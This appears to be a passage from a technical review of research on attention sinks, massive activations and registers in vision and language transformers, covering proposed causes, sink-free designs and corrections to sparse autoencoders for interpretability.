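
In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) studied bright spots in the attention maps of DINOv2, a model that Meta trained on images without labels. The spots coincided with patches whose output vectors were unusually long. In the largest model, most output vectors had a norm (length) below 100, but 2.37% had one above 150. These outliers emerged around layer 15 of 40. They appeared only after about a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They usually occurred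 where a patch closely resembled its neighbours, often in a uniform background. Bondarenko and colleagues had found a similar pattern in a small vision transformer, where background patches received most of a head's attention and had shorter value vectors than other patches.

Darcet and colleagues then trained linear probes on single patches to find out what the outliers contained. The probes could locate an ordinary patch in the image 41.7% of the time, but an outlier only 22.8% of the time. They also reconstructed a patch's pixels less accurately from outliers. But a probe identifying the type of aircraft in a photograph was right 79.1% of the time when given one outlier patch and only 17.1% when given one ordinary patch. The researchers concluded that the model learns to recognize redundant patches, discards their content and reuses them to store information about the whole image. They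 object to this only because it happens in the image patches, where it overwrites local information.

This explanation differs from the no-op account, but both suggest giving the model a dedicated place outside the image. Darcet and colleagues added a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input and discarded their outputs at the end. They trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP (trained to match images with captions) and DeiT-III (trained on labelled images) with and without registers. With registers, the long vectors disappeared from the patches in all three models. One register was enough to remove the visible spots from DINOv2's attention maps. The researchers used four, which added less than 2% to the computation.

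The attention maps themselves they judged by eye. The benefit is easier to measure in tasks that depend on clean patch features:

- In object discovery, an algorithm called LOST locates objects without labels by comparing patches. Its success rate on a standard image set rose from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2 and from 11.7% to 27.1% with DeiT-III, but fell from 38.8% to 37.1% with OpenCLIP. For OpenCLIP the researchers had given LOST the value vectors, which were already free of visible artefacts.
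- Dense prediction requires an answer for every pixel. With DINOv2, the score for labelling regions of an image rose from 46.6 to 47.9, and the error in estimating depth fell from 0.378 to 0.366. DeiT-III barely changed on either task.

The registers took over the role of the outliers almost completely, and so became sinks themselves. In DINOv2, all the long vectors were at the registers, and a probe on a single register recognized aircraft about as well (71.1%) as a probe on an outlier patch had (73.3%). The other patches held about as much local information as before, so the gain comes from repairing a small share of patches that had interfered with methods that compare patches across the whole image.

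Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* that registers clean up the attention maps of the largest DINOv2 model. But in the second-largest version they tested, they also found bright spots that did not correspond to long vectors. So in vision models too, a token can receive high attention without having a large activation. Registers improved image classification slightly at all four model sizes. The smallest model gained 0.5 percentage points even though its output has no outliers, and the largest gained 0.4, so at least part of the improvement probably does not come from removing outliers.

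Sinks in vision models may not have a single cause either. *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* compares five model families. In DINOv2, the sinks were at the same four corner patches in every image, and swapping the position embeddings of corner and centre patches moved the sinks to the centre. In CLIP, the main sink is the class token, and it depends on a different learned vector. DiT, an image generator, has almost no sinks: its strongest one received 3.7 times the median attention, compared with 292 times in DINOv2. The paper attributes this to DiT's gates, which are close to zero, and concludes that models can avoid sinks without registers. That is plausible, but DiT differs from the other models in many ways. Its gates are also the same for every token in an image, and in the Qwen ablation a gate of this kind left most of the sink in place, though that gate was much further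 open.

### Moving the outliers without retraining

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a way to add a register to a trained model. In OpenCLIP, the outliers appear after the feed-forward block of layer 6, and fewer than ten neurons in that block are consistently very active at the outlier patches. To find such neurons automatically, the researchers located the outliers in a set of images, averaged each neuron's activation at those positions, and selected those with the highest averages, using 10 neurons in OpenCLIP and 45 in DINOv2.

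They then added one all-zero token to the input. For each image, they copied each selected neuron's highest activation to the new token and set that neuron to zero everywhere else. The outliers moved to the new token, leaving none on the image patches. The same procedure with random neurons had no such effect, which is strong evidence that the selected neurons control where outliers form.

This method allows a cleaner comparison than training a second model because the weights stay the same. The table shows the results for the large version of DINOv2. The last two rows come from a direct test of the attention maps, which turns the class token's map into an outline of the object and compares it with a human annotation. Overlap is the area the two outlines share divided by the total area they cover.

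| Measure | Original | Trained registers | Test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification accuracy | 86.3% | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| Region labelling, overlap | 48.2% | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.378 |
| Object discovery | 32.2% | 56.2% | 53.8% |
| Object outline from attention map, overlap | 38.3% | 33.9% | 38.9% |
| Object outline from attention map, pixels correct | 87.6% | 91.4% | 87.6% |

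The test-time register achieved nearly all the gain in object discovery. Results for attention maps are less clear. The model with trained registers got more pixels right than the original but had lower overlap, which can happen if a map marks too little of each object. The test-time register barely changed either score. In OpenCLIP, it raised the overlap from 34.7% to 40.0% but lowered the share of correct pixels from 76.0% to 74.2%. Maps that look much cleaner are thus only sometimes better at showing where the object is.

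Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the model needs the outliers. When they set the selected neurons to zero in OpenCLIP without providing a register, accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. They then gave each head a fixed extra key and value, averaged from a register's keys and values over 1,000 images. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, and no long vectors remained. An average over so many images can't carry information about the image being classified. For classification, at least, the model seems to need a constant from the outliers, not the information about the whole image that probes can read from them.

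### What registers and outlier patches contain

Two studies used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to examine the contents in more detail. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs on registers and on outlier patches from layer 8 of the small DINOv2 model, with and without registers. An AI model captioned each feature from the image patches that activated it most. The register features mostly corresponded to high-level concepts, and the outlier features to texture and background. The researchers propose that outlier patches serve as a "texture sink".

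Varma and colleagues also removed the five most active features and measured how much the model's later representations changed. Cosine similarity with the originals fell by 48.17% for registers and by 0.31% for outliers. But removing the five least active register features lowered it by nearly as much (47.05%), so the drop is weak evidence of what the features mean. They attribute it to a general failure that occurs when an intervention disrupts more than one register. The SAE may also be responsible, because the intervention replaces each register with the SAE's reconstruction, which had a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 with the original. This could cause much of the drop whichever features are removed.

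The choice of model also weakens the result for outliers. Varma and colleagues labelled the 2.37% of patches with the longest vectors as outliers, a share that Darcet and colleagues had measured in the largest DINOv2 model. But Varma and colleagues used the small model, and neither Darcet and colleagues nor Baxevanakis and colleagues found outliers in its output. The "outlier" features may therefore describe ordinary background patches, which would explain both the textures and the tiny effect of removing the features.

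*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) describes a larger dictionary of 32,000 features for DINOv2 with registers. Hundreds of them were active only on registers and responded to properties of the whole scene, such as lighting, motion blur and lens distortion, rather than to particular objects. This fits the idea that registers hold global information, but not the finding by Varma and colleagues that register features form object-like semantic categories. Either way, someone who analyses only the model's image patches would miss these features.

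### What the view predicts

If sinks are artefacts that obstruct interpretability tools, those tools should work better on a sink-free model than on a matched model with sinks. Heads that stand out on an attention map should more often matter when researchers intervene on them. An SAE of the same size should reconstruct ordinary tokens better, and SAEs from separate training runs should share more features. Probes should train in fewer steps and depend less on how researchers scale the activations, though their final accuracy may stay the same. A monitor's scores should change less when developers quantize the model, so a threshold chosen at full precision should still work. This last prediction assumes that the sink-free design also shrinks outlier features, which none of the register studies tested.

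The predictions also depend on the variant. The value gate in the Qwen ablation shrank massive activations but left most of the sink, so it should help SAEs more than it helps people who read attention maps. Registers keep the large values but confine them to positions that a tool can skip, so they should help any tool that reads only the other tokens. Delisle and Tan could test this directly by training SAEs on DINOv2 with and without registers.

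## The view that sinks do necessary work, which removal relocates

Other researchers argue that sinks do useful work, and that a model without them must do the same work another way. They disagree about what the work is, and none of them tested interpretability tools. The argument still matters to people who use such tools, because a model whose attention maps show no sinks may still do the same computation in a part that nobody examines.

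### Sinks as a brake on mixing

Over many layers, or in a long text, the averaging in attention can make the token vectors so similar that the model loses the differences between them. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks prevent such over-mixing. They derive a limit on how strongly a small change to token i can affect token j after L layers:

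‖∂xⱼ⁽ᴸ⁾ / ∂xᵢ⁽⁰⁾‖ ≤ Cᴸ Σ ᾱ⁽¹⁾ᾱ⁽²⁾ ⋯ ᾱ⁽ᴸ⁾

The sum runs over all paths from i to j. Each ᾱ is the attention weight at one step of the path, summed over heads, plus a term for information that stays in place in the residual stream. C limits how much a single layer can amplify a change. Suppose each layer has one head, and every token's attention weight on the first token is 0.9. A path with three hops between later tokens then carries a factor of at most 0.1³, or 0.001. The first token can't relay the change either, because the causal mask blocks information from later tokens.

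To test this, Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a text given to Gemma 7B (for example, "greatest" to "best") and measured how much the vectors of all tokens changed. The vectors changed much more when they removed the start marker, which is the sink in this model.

If sinks limit mixing, they should be stronger in longer texts and larger models, where mixing is a greater risk, and both predictions held. Models with 120 million parameters developed almost no sinks when trained on sequences of 128 tokens, but many when trained on sequences of 2,048. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with an average weight above 0.8 on the first token was 46% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. The no-op account could also explain this increase with model size, since larger models may have more specialized heads and therefore more idle ones at any given token.

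Other results from Barbero and colleagues suggest that a model can do without most of its sinks. They trained models in which tokens could attend only within their own document, and two of these had the same loss, 2.67, with sink ratios of 28% and 91%. In a model trained with the start marker always in first position, removing the marker eliminated the sinks and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, but training had made this model dependent on the marker.

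*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* extends the argument by proposing that sinks and massive activations together prevent over-mixing. A gate can prevent this too, because a head with a closed gate passes nothing on. Over-mixing may therefore explain why models benefit from idle heads, but not why an idle head would need a sink.

### Compressed representations in the middle layers

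Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, connect sinks to another property of language models. In the middle layers, most of the variation in the token vectors lies along very few directions. The researchers trace this compression to massive activations. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The strength of the leading direction is then

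σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the other vectors align with the first. The strengths of all directions add up to M + R, so a very large M forces one direction to dominate. In the earlier example, where two entries of the first token made up 98% of the sum of squares, the leading direction holds at least that share even if α is zero.

They then removed the first feed-forward block's contribution to the start marker in Llama 3 8B. Neither the massive activations nor the sinks formed. Entropy, which is close to zero when one direction dominates, stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. This shows that the sinks and the drop in entropy both depend on massive activations in that trained model. Sinks may not always need them, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models that had sinks but much smaller activations.

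Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that early layers mix information broadly, middle layers compress it and stop mixing, and late layers expand it again to predict the next token. They point out that linear probes work best at 25% to 75% of a model's depth, where compression is strongest, and suggest that compression helps concentrate useful features. Shi and colleagues instead see massive activations as a drawback because they make representations less diverse and constrain attention in later layers.

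The theorem doesn't settle which is right. One very long vector makes its direction dominate, whatever the other vectors look like, so low entropy alone isn't evidence that the ordinary tokens are compressed. Removing the massive activation could raise the entropy without changing what a probe can read from any other token.

### When softmax needs a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) gives the clearest argument that sinks are necessary, a proof about a simple task. Each text begins with a start marker and contains one trigger token at a random position. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far except the start marker. Everywhere else it must output zero.

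Some heads in real models behave similarly. Barbero and colleagues describe one in Gemma 7B that becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker, which has the shortest value vector of any token in the text.

The theorem covers models with a single softmax attention layer. For any small ε and δ, there is an error level η such that every model with a worst-case error below η has a sink: with probability at least 1 − δ, it gives the start marker a weight of at least 1 − ε at every position except the trigger. The proof is by contradiction:

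1. Suppose a nearly perfect model gives an ordinary token substantial weight at a position where the output must be zero. The token's value vector must then be close to zero. Ran-Milo rules out that several tokens cancel each other by looking at shorter texts, where fewer tokens are available to do so.
2. At the trigger, the model needs the same value vector to compute the average. Take two texts that differ only in this token. Their correct outputs differ, but the token's value vector is close to zero in both, so the model can't produce the difference.

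A second theorem covers models with several attention layers, but it guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one position. In Ran-Milo's experiments, a four-layer model with four heads per layer solved the task even though one of its heads had no sink.

Ran-Milo also proves that ReLU attention can solve the task perfectly without a sink. The scores can be a positive constant at the trigger position and zero everywhere else. The head then averages the tokens at the trigger and outputs zero elsewhere, which is possible because its weights don't have to sum to one. As predicted, trained softmax models put nearly all their attention at non-trigger positions on the start marker, while trained ReLU models put almost none there. The two solved the task about equally well. The need for a sink therefore comes from softmax rather than the task, and Ran-Milo explicitly limits the claim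 to softmax.

Even for softmax, the result may not hold for complete transformers, because the models in the proof have no feed-forward blocks. Such a block could in principle detect that the trigger is absent and cancel an unwanted average.

The practical advice Ran-Milo draws from the theorem partly supports the designers of sink-free variants. Penalizing attention to the first token while keeping softmax may move the sink to another position, head or layer. Gates and attention without normalization avoid this.

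### Outliers as rescaling factors

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue that very large values are useful because of the normalization that follows them. In the earlier example, normalization turned 4,096 entries of about 0.2 into entries of about 1. If one entry is 20 instead, the others become only about 0.54, so the model can roughly halve them by changing a single number. The outlier becomes about 54, but the model then multiplies each dimension by a trained weight. In one model with 24.6 billion parameters, this weight was as low as 0.004 in the outlier dimension, which would reduce 54 to about 0.2. The outlier therefore rescales the other dimensions but contributes little itself.

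An attention sink has the same effect on a head. If the sink receives weight aₛ and has a value vector close to zero, the head's output is roughly (1 − aₛ) times what it would be without the sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* compares this to a mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of a network are active for each token.

Most of the experiments by Qiu and colleagues used models with 2 billion parameters, trained on 120 billion tokens:

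| Training set-up | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Standard, activations clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Standard, activations clipped at 100 | – | Training diverged |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalization | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, activations clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention, trained scaling before normalization | 640 | 1.954 |
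| Gated attention, second gate after normalization | 430 | 1.951 |

Clipping the outliers harmed the standard model much more than the gated one. The last two designs rescale in other ways. One multiplies each dimension by a trained number before normalization, which moves the outlier from the activations into the weights. The other adds a gate after normalization, which shrank the largest activation by a factor of more than six compared with gated attention alone and slightly lowered the loss.

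Qiu and colleagues found a large loss in quality with DynamicTanh, while Sun, Canziani and colleagues found none. One possible reason is that DynamicTanh is sensitive to the learning rate. In the 2-billion-parameter experiments, it converged only at about a ninth of the standard learning rate.

Qiu and colleagues, in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, call outliers essential mechanisms for rescaling. Their experiments support the narrower claim that models train better when they have some way to rescale. A gate can do the rescaling instead, and the outliers are then much smaller. They leave open why rescaling helps training.

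### Two kinds of sink that look alike

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, show that two different computations can produce the same bright column in an attention map. In a no-op sink, the sink token's value vector is close to zero, whereas in a broadcast sink it has an ordinary size, so the head adds a multiple of it at many positions.

The researchers distinguish them with two measurements. The first is the length of the sink's value vector. If the sink receives at least 1 − ε of the attention, the head's output is no longer than δ, and no value vector is longer than V, then

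‖vₛ‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and V = 1, the sink's value vector can be at most 0.063 long. A head that attends almost entirely to one token can therefore be idle only if that token's value vector is very short.

The second measurement is the stable rank of the head's output over all positions, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A stable rank of 1 means that every position received a multiple of the same vector, which is what a broadcast sink produces. If the multiples are all equal, the differences between tokens are unchanged, so a broadcast sink need not make tokens more alike.

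Fesser and colleagues checked these signatures on two small tasks that used random vectors as tokens. In the no-op task, a head had to add nothing for some tokens and cancel the content of the others. It learned to give a dedicated sink 99.3% of its attention for the first group and 1.2% for the second. The sink's value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.87 for ordinary tokens. Setting the sink's value vector to zero left the error at 0.019. Replacing it with an ordinary value vector raised the error to 0.50, and blocking attention to the sink raised it to 0.14.

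In the broadcast task, a two-layer model had to find one source token and add a rotated copy of it to every position. The content of the sink mattered in this task. When the researchers replaced the value vector of the second layer's sink with the one from another example, the output changed to match the other example's source, and the error against that new target fell from 1.91 to 0.23. An ordinary value vector from the other example changed the output about as much, but in the wrong direction, and the error rose to 2.12.

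Both kinds also occur in pretrained vision transformers. In the largest DINOv2 model, most sinks in early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length and outputs with a stable rank of about 1. In the version with registers, the registers absorbed most of the attention but were also sinks of both kinds, mostly no-ops.

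In pretrained models, setting a no-op sink's value vector to zero barely changed the final patch vectors, while zeroing a broadcast sink's value vector changed them substantially. Replacing the broadcast sink's value vector with the sink vector from a different image had a much smaller effect than zeroing it. The shared vector therefore seems to be largely the same for every image, which makes these sinks closer to a constant bias than to a channel for information about the whole scene. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that a fixed key and value could replace the outliers in OpenCLIP without lowering its classification accuracy.

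### What happened when the researchers removed sinks

Fesser and colleagues then trained four versions of ViT-L, a vision transformer with 24 layers, on ImageNet for 50 epochs. One was standard, one had gated attention, one had a global pathway, and one had both. In each layer, the pathway computes a weighted average of all tokens and adds it to every token, so the model can share information without attending to any particular position.

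In the broadcast task, adding the pathway wasn't enough to remove the sink. The model kept using its attention heads to share the information, and the strongest sink in the second layer still received 91% of the attention. The researchers therefore added a penalty on the part of the attention output that is the same for all tokens. This reduced the share to 6% and barely changed the error. They also used the penalty in both ViT-L models with a pathway.

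The sink counts cover all 368 heads in layers 1 to 23. A head counted as having a sink if at least 90% of positions gave the same token at least half of their attention. The sink counted as a no-op if the length of its value vector was at most 0.2 times the average length of the others, and as broadcast if it was at least 0.5 times that average. The last three columns show linear probes' accuracy in classifying images and their overlap scores in labelling image regions on two datasets.

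| Model | No-op sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K overlap | VOC 2012 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% | 21.2% | 60.1% |
| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% | 21.6% | 59.5% |
| Global pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% | 18.1% | 52.7% |
| Gate, global pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% | 21.7% | 61.0% |

The gate removed the no-op sinks but produced many more broadcast sinks. Adding the pathway and the penalty then reduced the broadcast sinks by 86%. The model with the fewest sinks had the worst representations on all three tests, so a low sink count isn't a good measure of a model's quality.

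These results come from only one trained model of each type. The two models with a pathway also started from a different setting for the strength of each layer's output, so the pathway may not be the only cause of the differences. The fall in no-op sinks depends on the counting rule. If every position must give the sink at least half of its attention, the standard model has only 0.02 no-op sinks per image to begin with. The rise in broadcast sinks appears under every rule the researchers tried.

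"Relocation" may also be the wrong word for what the gate did. The standard model had sinks in about 0.1% of its heads and the gated model in about 1%, so most of the new sinks can't be old ones that moved. Some of the new sinks may not be broadcasting, because the count uses the length of the value vector before the gate acts. A head with a closed gate can attend to an ordinary token and still add nothing, much as in Wang's model with a value gate. The interventions that could distinguish heads that broadcast from heads that add nothing were on pretrained models without this gate.

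A separate set of models, with three training runs of each type, provides firmer evidence about quality. With 100 epochs of training, the overlap score on VOC 2012 was 43.8% for the standard model, 48.0% with a gate, 49.9% with registers and 52.2% with both. These scores aren't comparable with those in the table because the probes differed. Gates and registers seem to help in partly different ways, as one would expect if sinks serve more than one function.

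All of this evidence for a shift from no-op to broadcast sinks comes from vision models, which have no causal mask and often have a class token. More than half of the sinks in the gated ViT-L were on the class token. In language models, the clearest case of relocation is the sink logit. In Wang's models, the phantom position received the attention that had gone to sinks, plus additional attention.

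Other language-model results show that one phenomenon can persist after another has shrunk. Qiu and colleagues found outlier features in gpt-oss, which has a sink logit, and in Qwen3-Next, which has gated attention. Models without these changes have similar features, so the changes probably left the features in place rather than moving them. In a small pilot, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that a gate cut the largest activation by 52%, while sink mass fell by only 17%, a drop within the variation between training runs.

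### Relocation to a known address

Supporters of sink-free designs can accept that the work is necessary and still prefer that another mechanism do it. To tell whether a head with a sink is idle, a researcher has to check both its attention weights and the sink's value vector. In a gated model, the gate's values show directly how much of the head's output gets through. Ran-Milo and Fesser et al. both recommend explicit mechanisms of this kind, though not for interpretability.

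The broadcast task shows what such a gain could look like. In a simplified version of the experiment, the model with the pathway and the penalty had an error of 0.36. Removing the second layer's attention output didn't change the error, but removing that layer's global pathway raised it to 1.65. A researcher could therefore locate the shared computation by switching off one component. Without the penalty, the model used both attention and the pathway, and neither alone accounted for the behaviour.

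An explicit component thus puts a function in a known location only if training makes the model use that component. A gate can handle no-ops but not broadcasting, and even the ViT-L with a gate, a pathway and a penalty had 0.53 broadcast sinks per image in its ordinary attention heads.

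## The view that the tools should be corrected instead: the case of sparse autoencoders

If massive activations distort a tool in a known way, researchers can correct the tool instead of changing the model. This requires no retraining, doesn't risk the model's capabilities, and works on models already in use. Most of the evidence for this view comes from two 2026 papers on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Both propose corrections, but neither argues against sink-free designs, so the general argument for correcting tools rather than models goes beyond what the papers claim.

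Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the middle-layer outputs of ten language models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text. They usually trained five SAEs per model, each from a different random seed. Most were TopK SAEs, which keep the 64 most active features at each token and set the rest to zero. PC1 accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in these outputs.

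### How one direction hides errors

Let w be PC1's share of the variance. Let E₁ be the fraction of PC1's variance that the SAE fails to reproduce, and let E₂ be the same fraction for everything outside PC1, which Delisle and Tan call the content. The total error is then

E = w·E₁ + (1 − w)·E₂

PC1 dominates the training loss, so the SAE learns to reproduce it almost perfectly. With E₁ close to zero,

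E₂ / E ≈ 1 / (1 − w)

For w = 0.97 this ratio is about 33, so an SAE that leaves 0.5% of the total variance unexplained would leave about 17% of the content unexplained. The formula matched the measured ratio to within 0.2% in the nine models where the researchers checked it. In the most extreme case, Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the content unexplained, almost 900 times the reported error.

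The ratio also depends on the length of the texts. Massive activations often occur at the first token, so they make up a larger share of the data when texts are short. For a publicly released Pythia-160M SAE, the ratio was 8.1 on texts of 128 tokens and 1.5 on texts of 2,049. Delisle and Tan cut their texts off at 128 tokens, so their figures may overstate the problem for SAEs trained on long texts.

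### Why the most important features do not recur

Researchers often select SAE features by importance, measured by how much the model's loss increases when they set a feature to zero. Delisle and Tan checked whether important features recur in an SAE trained from another seed. They counted a feature as recurring if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of any feature in the other SAE. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features did not recur, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. Three Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B gave similar results. In the two Gemma models, where PC1 had its smallest shares, 87% and 92% of the top 50 recurred.

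The reason is that an SAE can rebuild PC1 in infinitely many ways. Suppose the signal is a·v, where v is a vector of length one along PC1. A single feature pointing along v can reproduce it with an activation of a. So can these two features together:

d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u
d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

Here u is any direction perpendicular to v. If both features have an activation of a/(2 cos θ), their components along u cancel and the sum is exactly a·v. TopK limits how many features are active but not how large their activations are, so it doesn't favour one solution over another. SAEs with different seeds therefore end up with different sets of features, which the researchers call tiles.

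This also explains why tiles look so important. With a = 100 and θ = 60°, each feature contributes 50 along v and about 87 sideways. Deleting one leaves the other's sideways contribution uncancelled, an error of about 87. To test this, the researchers deleted only the sideways part of each top-50 feature, which leaves the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In four models, this caused 88% to 100% of the damage caused by deleting the whole feature.

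Tiles make up only about 1% of an SAE's features, but they use up its capacity at tokens with massive activations. At these tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active features were partly aligned with PC1.

Part of the problem is how researchers measure a feature's importance. Setting a feature to zero is a drastic change at a token where it is normally very active. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced its activation with another of its nonzero values, without changing the SAE, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 features recurred, but only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's did.

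### Three repairs

The main repair is PC1 bypass. The researchers subtract the mean μ and the PC1 component from each activation x, train the SAE on what is left, and add both back to its output:

p = (v·(x − μ)) v
x̂ = SAE(x − μ − p) + μ + p

The language model thus still receives the massive activations it depends on.

For an existing SAE, they propose a simpler repair, excluding from the importance ranking any feature whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 is 0.01 or more. This removes 0.7% to 3.9% of features and requires no training. The table compares the two repairs in five of the models.

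| Model | PC1's share | Top 50 shared, standard | Top 50 shared, bypass | Top 50 shared, exclusion | Content error, standard | Content error, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 5.5% | 73.0% | 77.5% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 6.0% | 92.0% | 90.0% | 22.7% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 39.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% | 25.5% | 24.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6.0% | 99.5% | 95.0% | 33.0% | 21.8% |
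| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 87.0% | 93.5% | 96.0% | 20.8% | 20.6% |

Both repairs made the most important features far more repeatable in the affected models. Bypass substantially reduced content error only in Qwen-2.5-7B. Replacing the original activations with the SAE's output damages the model's predictions, and bypass reduced this damage by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by at most 11% in the other models. Exclusion cannot improve the reconstruction because it leaves the SAE unchanged.

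One direction seems to cause nearly all of the instability. In Pythia-160M, removing the first principal component raised the sharing rate of the top 50 from 4% to 86%, and removing up to 50 components gave rates between 74% and 90%.

The remaining repair adds a penalty on the sum of activations to the training objective. This should favour a single feature along v, which has an activation of 100 in the example above, over the two tiles, which total 200. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the sharing rate of the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed sparsity and reconstruction by less than 1%. But instead of replacing the partly aligned features with a single one, it increased their number from 65 to 1,307 per SAE, and most of them now recurred. The penalty also leaves PC1 in the score, so variance explained is as misleading as before.

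### Whether the repaired SAEs are more useful

Repeatable features are not necessarily more useful, and the evidence on whether they are is mixed. Delisle and Tan first tried sparse probing, which trains a classifier on a few SAE features. With 20 features, average accuracy across four text classification tasks differed by less than one percentage point between standard and bypass SAEs in all eight models tested.

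They also tested automated interpretability, in which one language model describes a feature from examples and another uses the description to predict where the feature is active in new text. Chance performance scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. For the 100 most important features, bypass raised the score in the five models with the least repeatable top features. In Pythia-1.4B, the score rose from 0.55 to 0.73, or from 0.67 to 0.74 when the two language models swapped roles.

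In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the score fell from 0.84 to 0.74, and in Gemma-2-2B from 0.80 to 0.76. Llama's tiles are active almost only at the start marker, which may make them easy to describe and predict, so losing them could lower the score without making the SAE worse. Bypass changed the scores of randomly chosen features by about 0.03 at most, so it mainly changes which features rank highest and does little to make a typical feature easier to describe.

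The clearest practical gain came from trying to make models switch between "is" and "are". The researchers chose five of the top 50 features and copied their activations from a sentence with a singular subject to one with a plural subject, or the reverse. With standard rankings, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. When the researchers excluded PC1-aligned features, it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases respectively. With bypass, it worked in 7%, 38% and 2%. In Gemma-2-2B, it worked in about 64% of cases under every condition. Since exclusion did about as well as bypass, people who use SAEs to find features for an intervention can get most of this benefit without retraining anything.

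Bypass also helped with crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on two sets of activations at once, for example from two stages of a model's training, to find what changed. In Pythia-1.4B, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 3–4% to 83–93%.

None of this made SAEs repeatable as a whole. With or without bypass, the sharing rate across all features was between 44% and 68%, so about a third or more of an SAE's features still depend on the random seed. The repaired SAEs also left 11% to 28% of the content unexplained.

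### Registers compared with bypass

Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on layer 8 patch activations from the base-size DINOv2, with and without trained registers. This is one of the few direct comparisons of a sink-free variant with a standard model on an interpretability task. They tested a third version as well, in which a register was added to the standard model after training, using the method of Jiang and colleagues.

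| Condition | PC1's share | Total error | Content error | All features shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 1.3% | 34.3% | 28.8% |
| Standard, PC1 bypass | 96.2% | 1.3% | 33.3% | 16.6% |
| Trained registers | 4.0% | 42.8% | 44.1% | 15.9% |
| Test-time register (50 neurons) | 4.0% | 41.5% | 42.9% | 13.8% |

Registers nearly closed the gap between total and content error, as supporters of sink-free designs would expect. The ordinary score is then roughly accurate, even for a reader who doesn't know about PC1. Bypass doesn't achieve this, because it adds PC1 back and the total error stays low.

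But the gap closed because the total error rose, not because the SAEs improved. Content error went up by 9 to 10 percentage points with registers, and fewer features recurred across seeds. If sinks were the main obstacle for SAEs, both measures should have improved. The error may have risen because the outlier patches also had variance outside PC1 that was easy to reconstruct. Without them, the SAE's score depends on the ordinary patches, which are harder to reconstruct.

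The experiment is small, with 512 training images from a dataset of tiny pictures. It also doesn't show whether the most important features became more repeatable, and those are the features that bypass helped most in language models.

### Scoring features by direction instead of size

*Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) argues for a different correction, making SAEs less sensitive to a vector's length in general. A standard SAE computes a feature's activation from the inner product of the feature's encoder direction and the token's vector, and this product is proportional to the vector's length. A long vector therefore activates many features strongly, even those that match its direction poorly. The model's own blocks barely use this length, since normalization removes it. Naihin and Stambler found that swapping the directions of random pairs of token vectors changed the model's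 output 219 times as much as swapping their lengths.

They replace the inner product with

sᵢ(x) = eᵇ ‖x‖ᵃ cos(x, wᵢ) + cᵢ

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and a, b and cᵢ are learned numbers. With a = 1 this is the standard score up to a constant factor, and with a = 0 only direction counts. Suppose one token has length 100 and a cosine similarity of 0.3 with a feature, and another has length 50 and a similarity of 0.5. The standard scores are 30 and 25, so the token that matches less well wins. With a = 0.26, the value that training arrived at, they are about 1.0 and 1.4 (leaving out b and cᵢ), and the better match wins.

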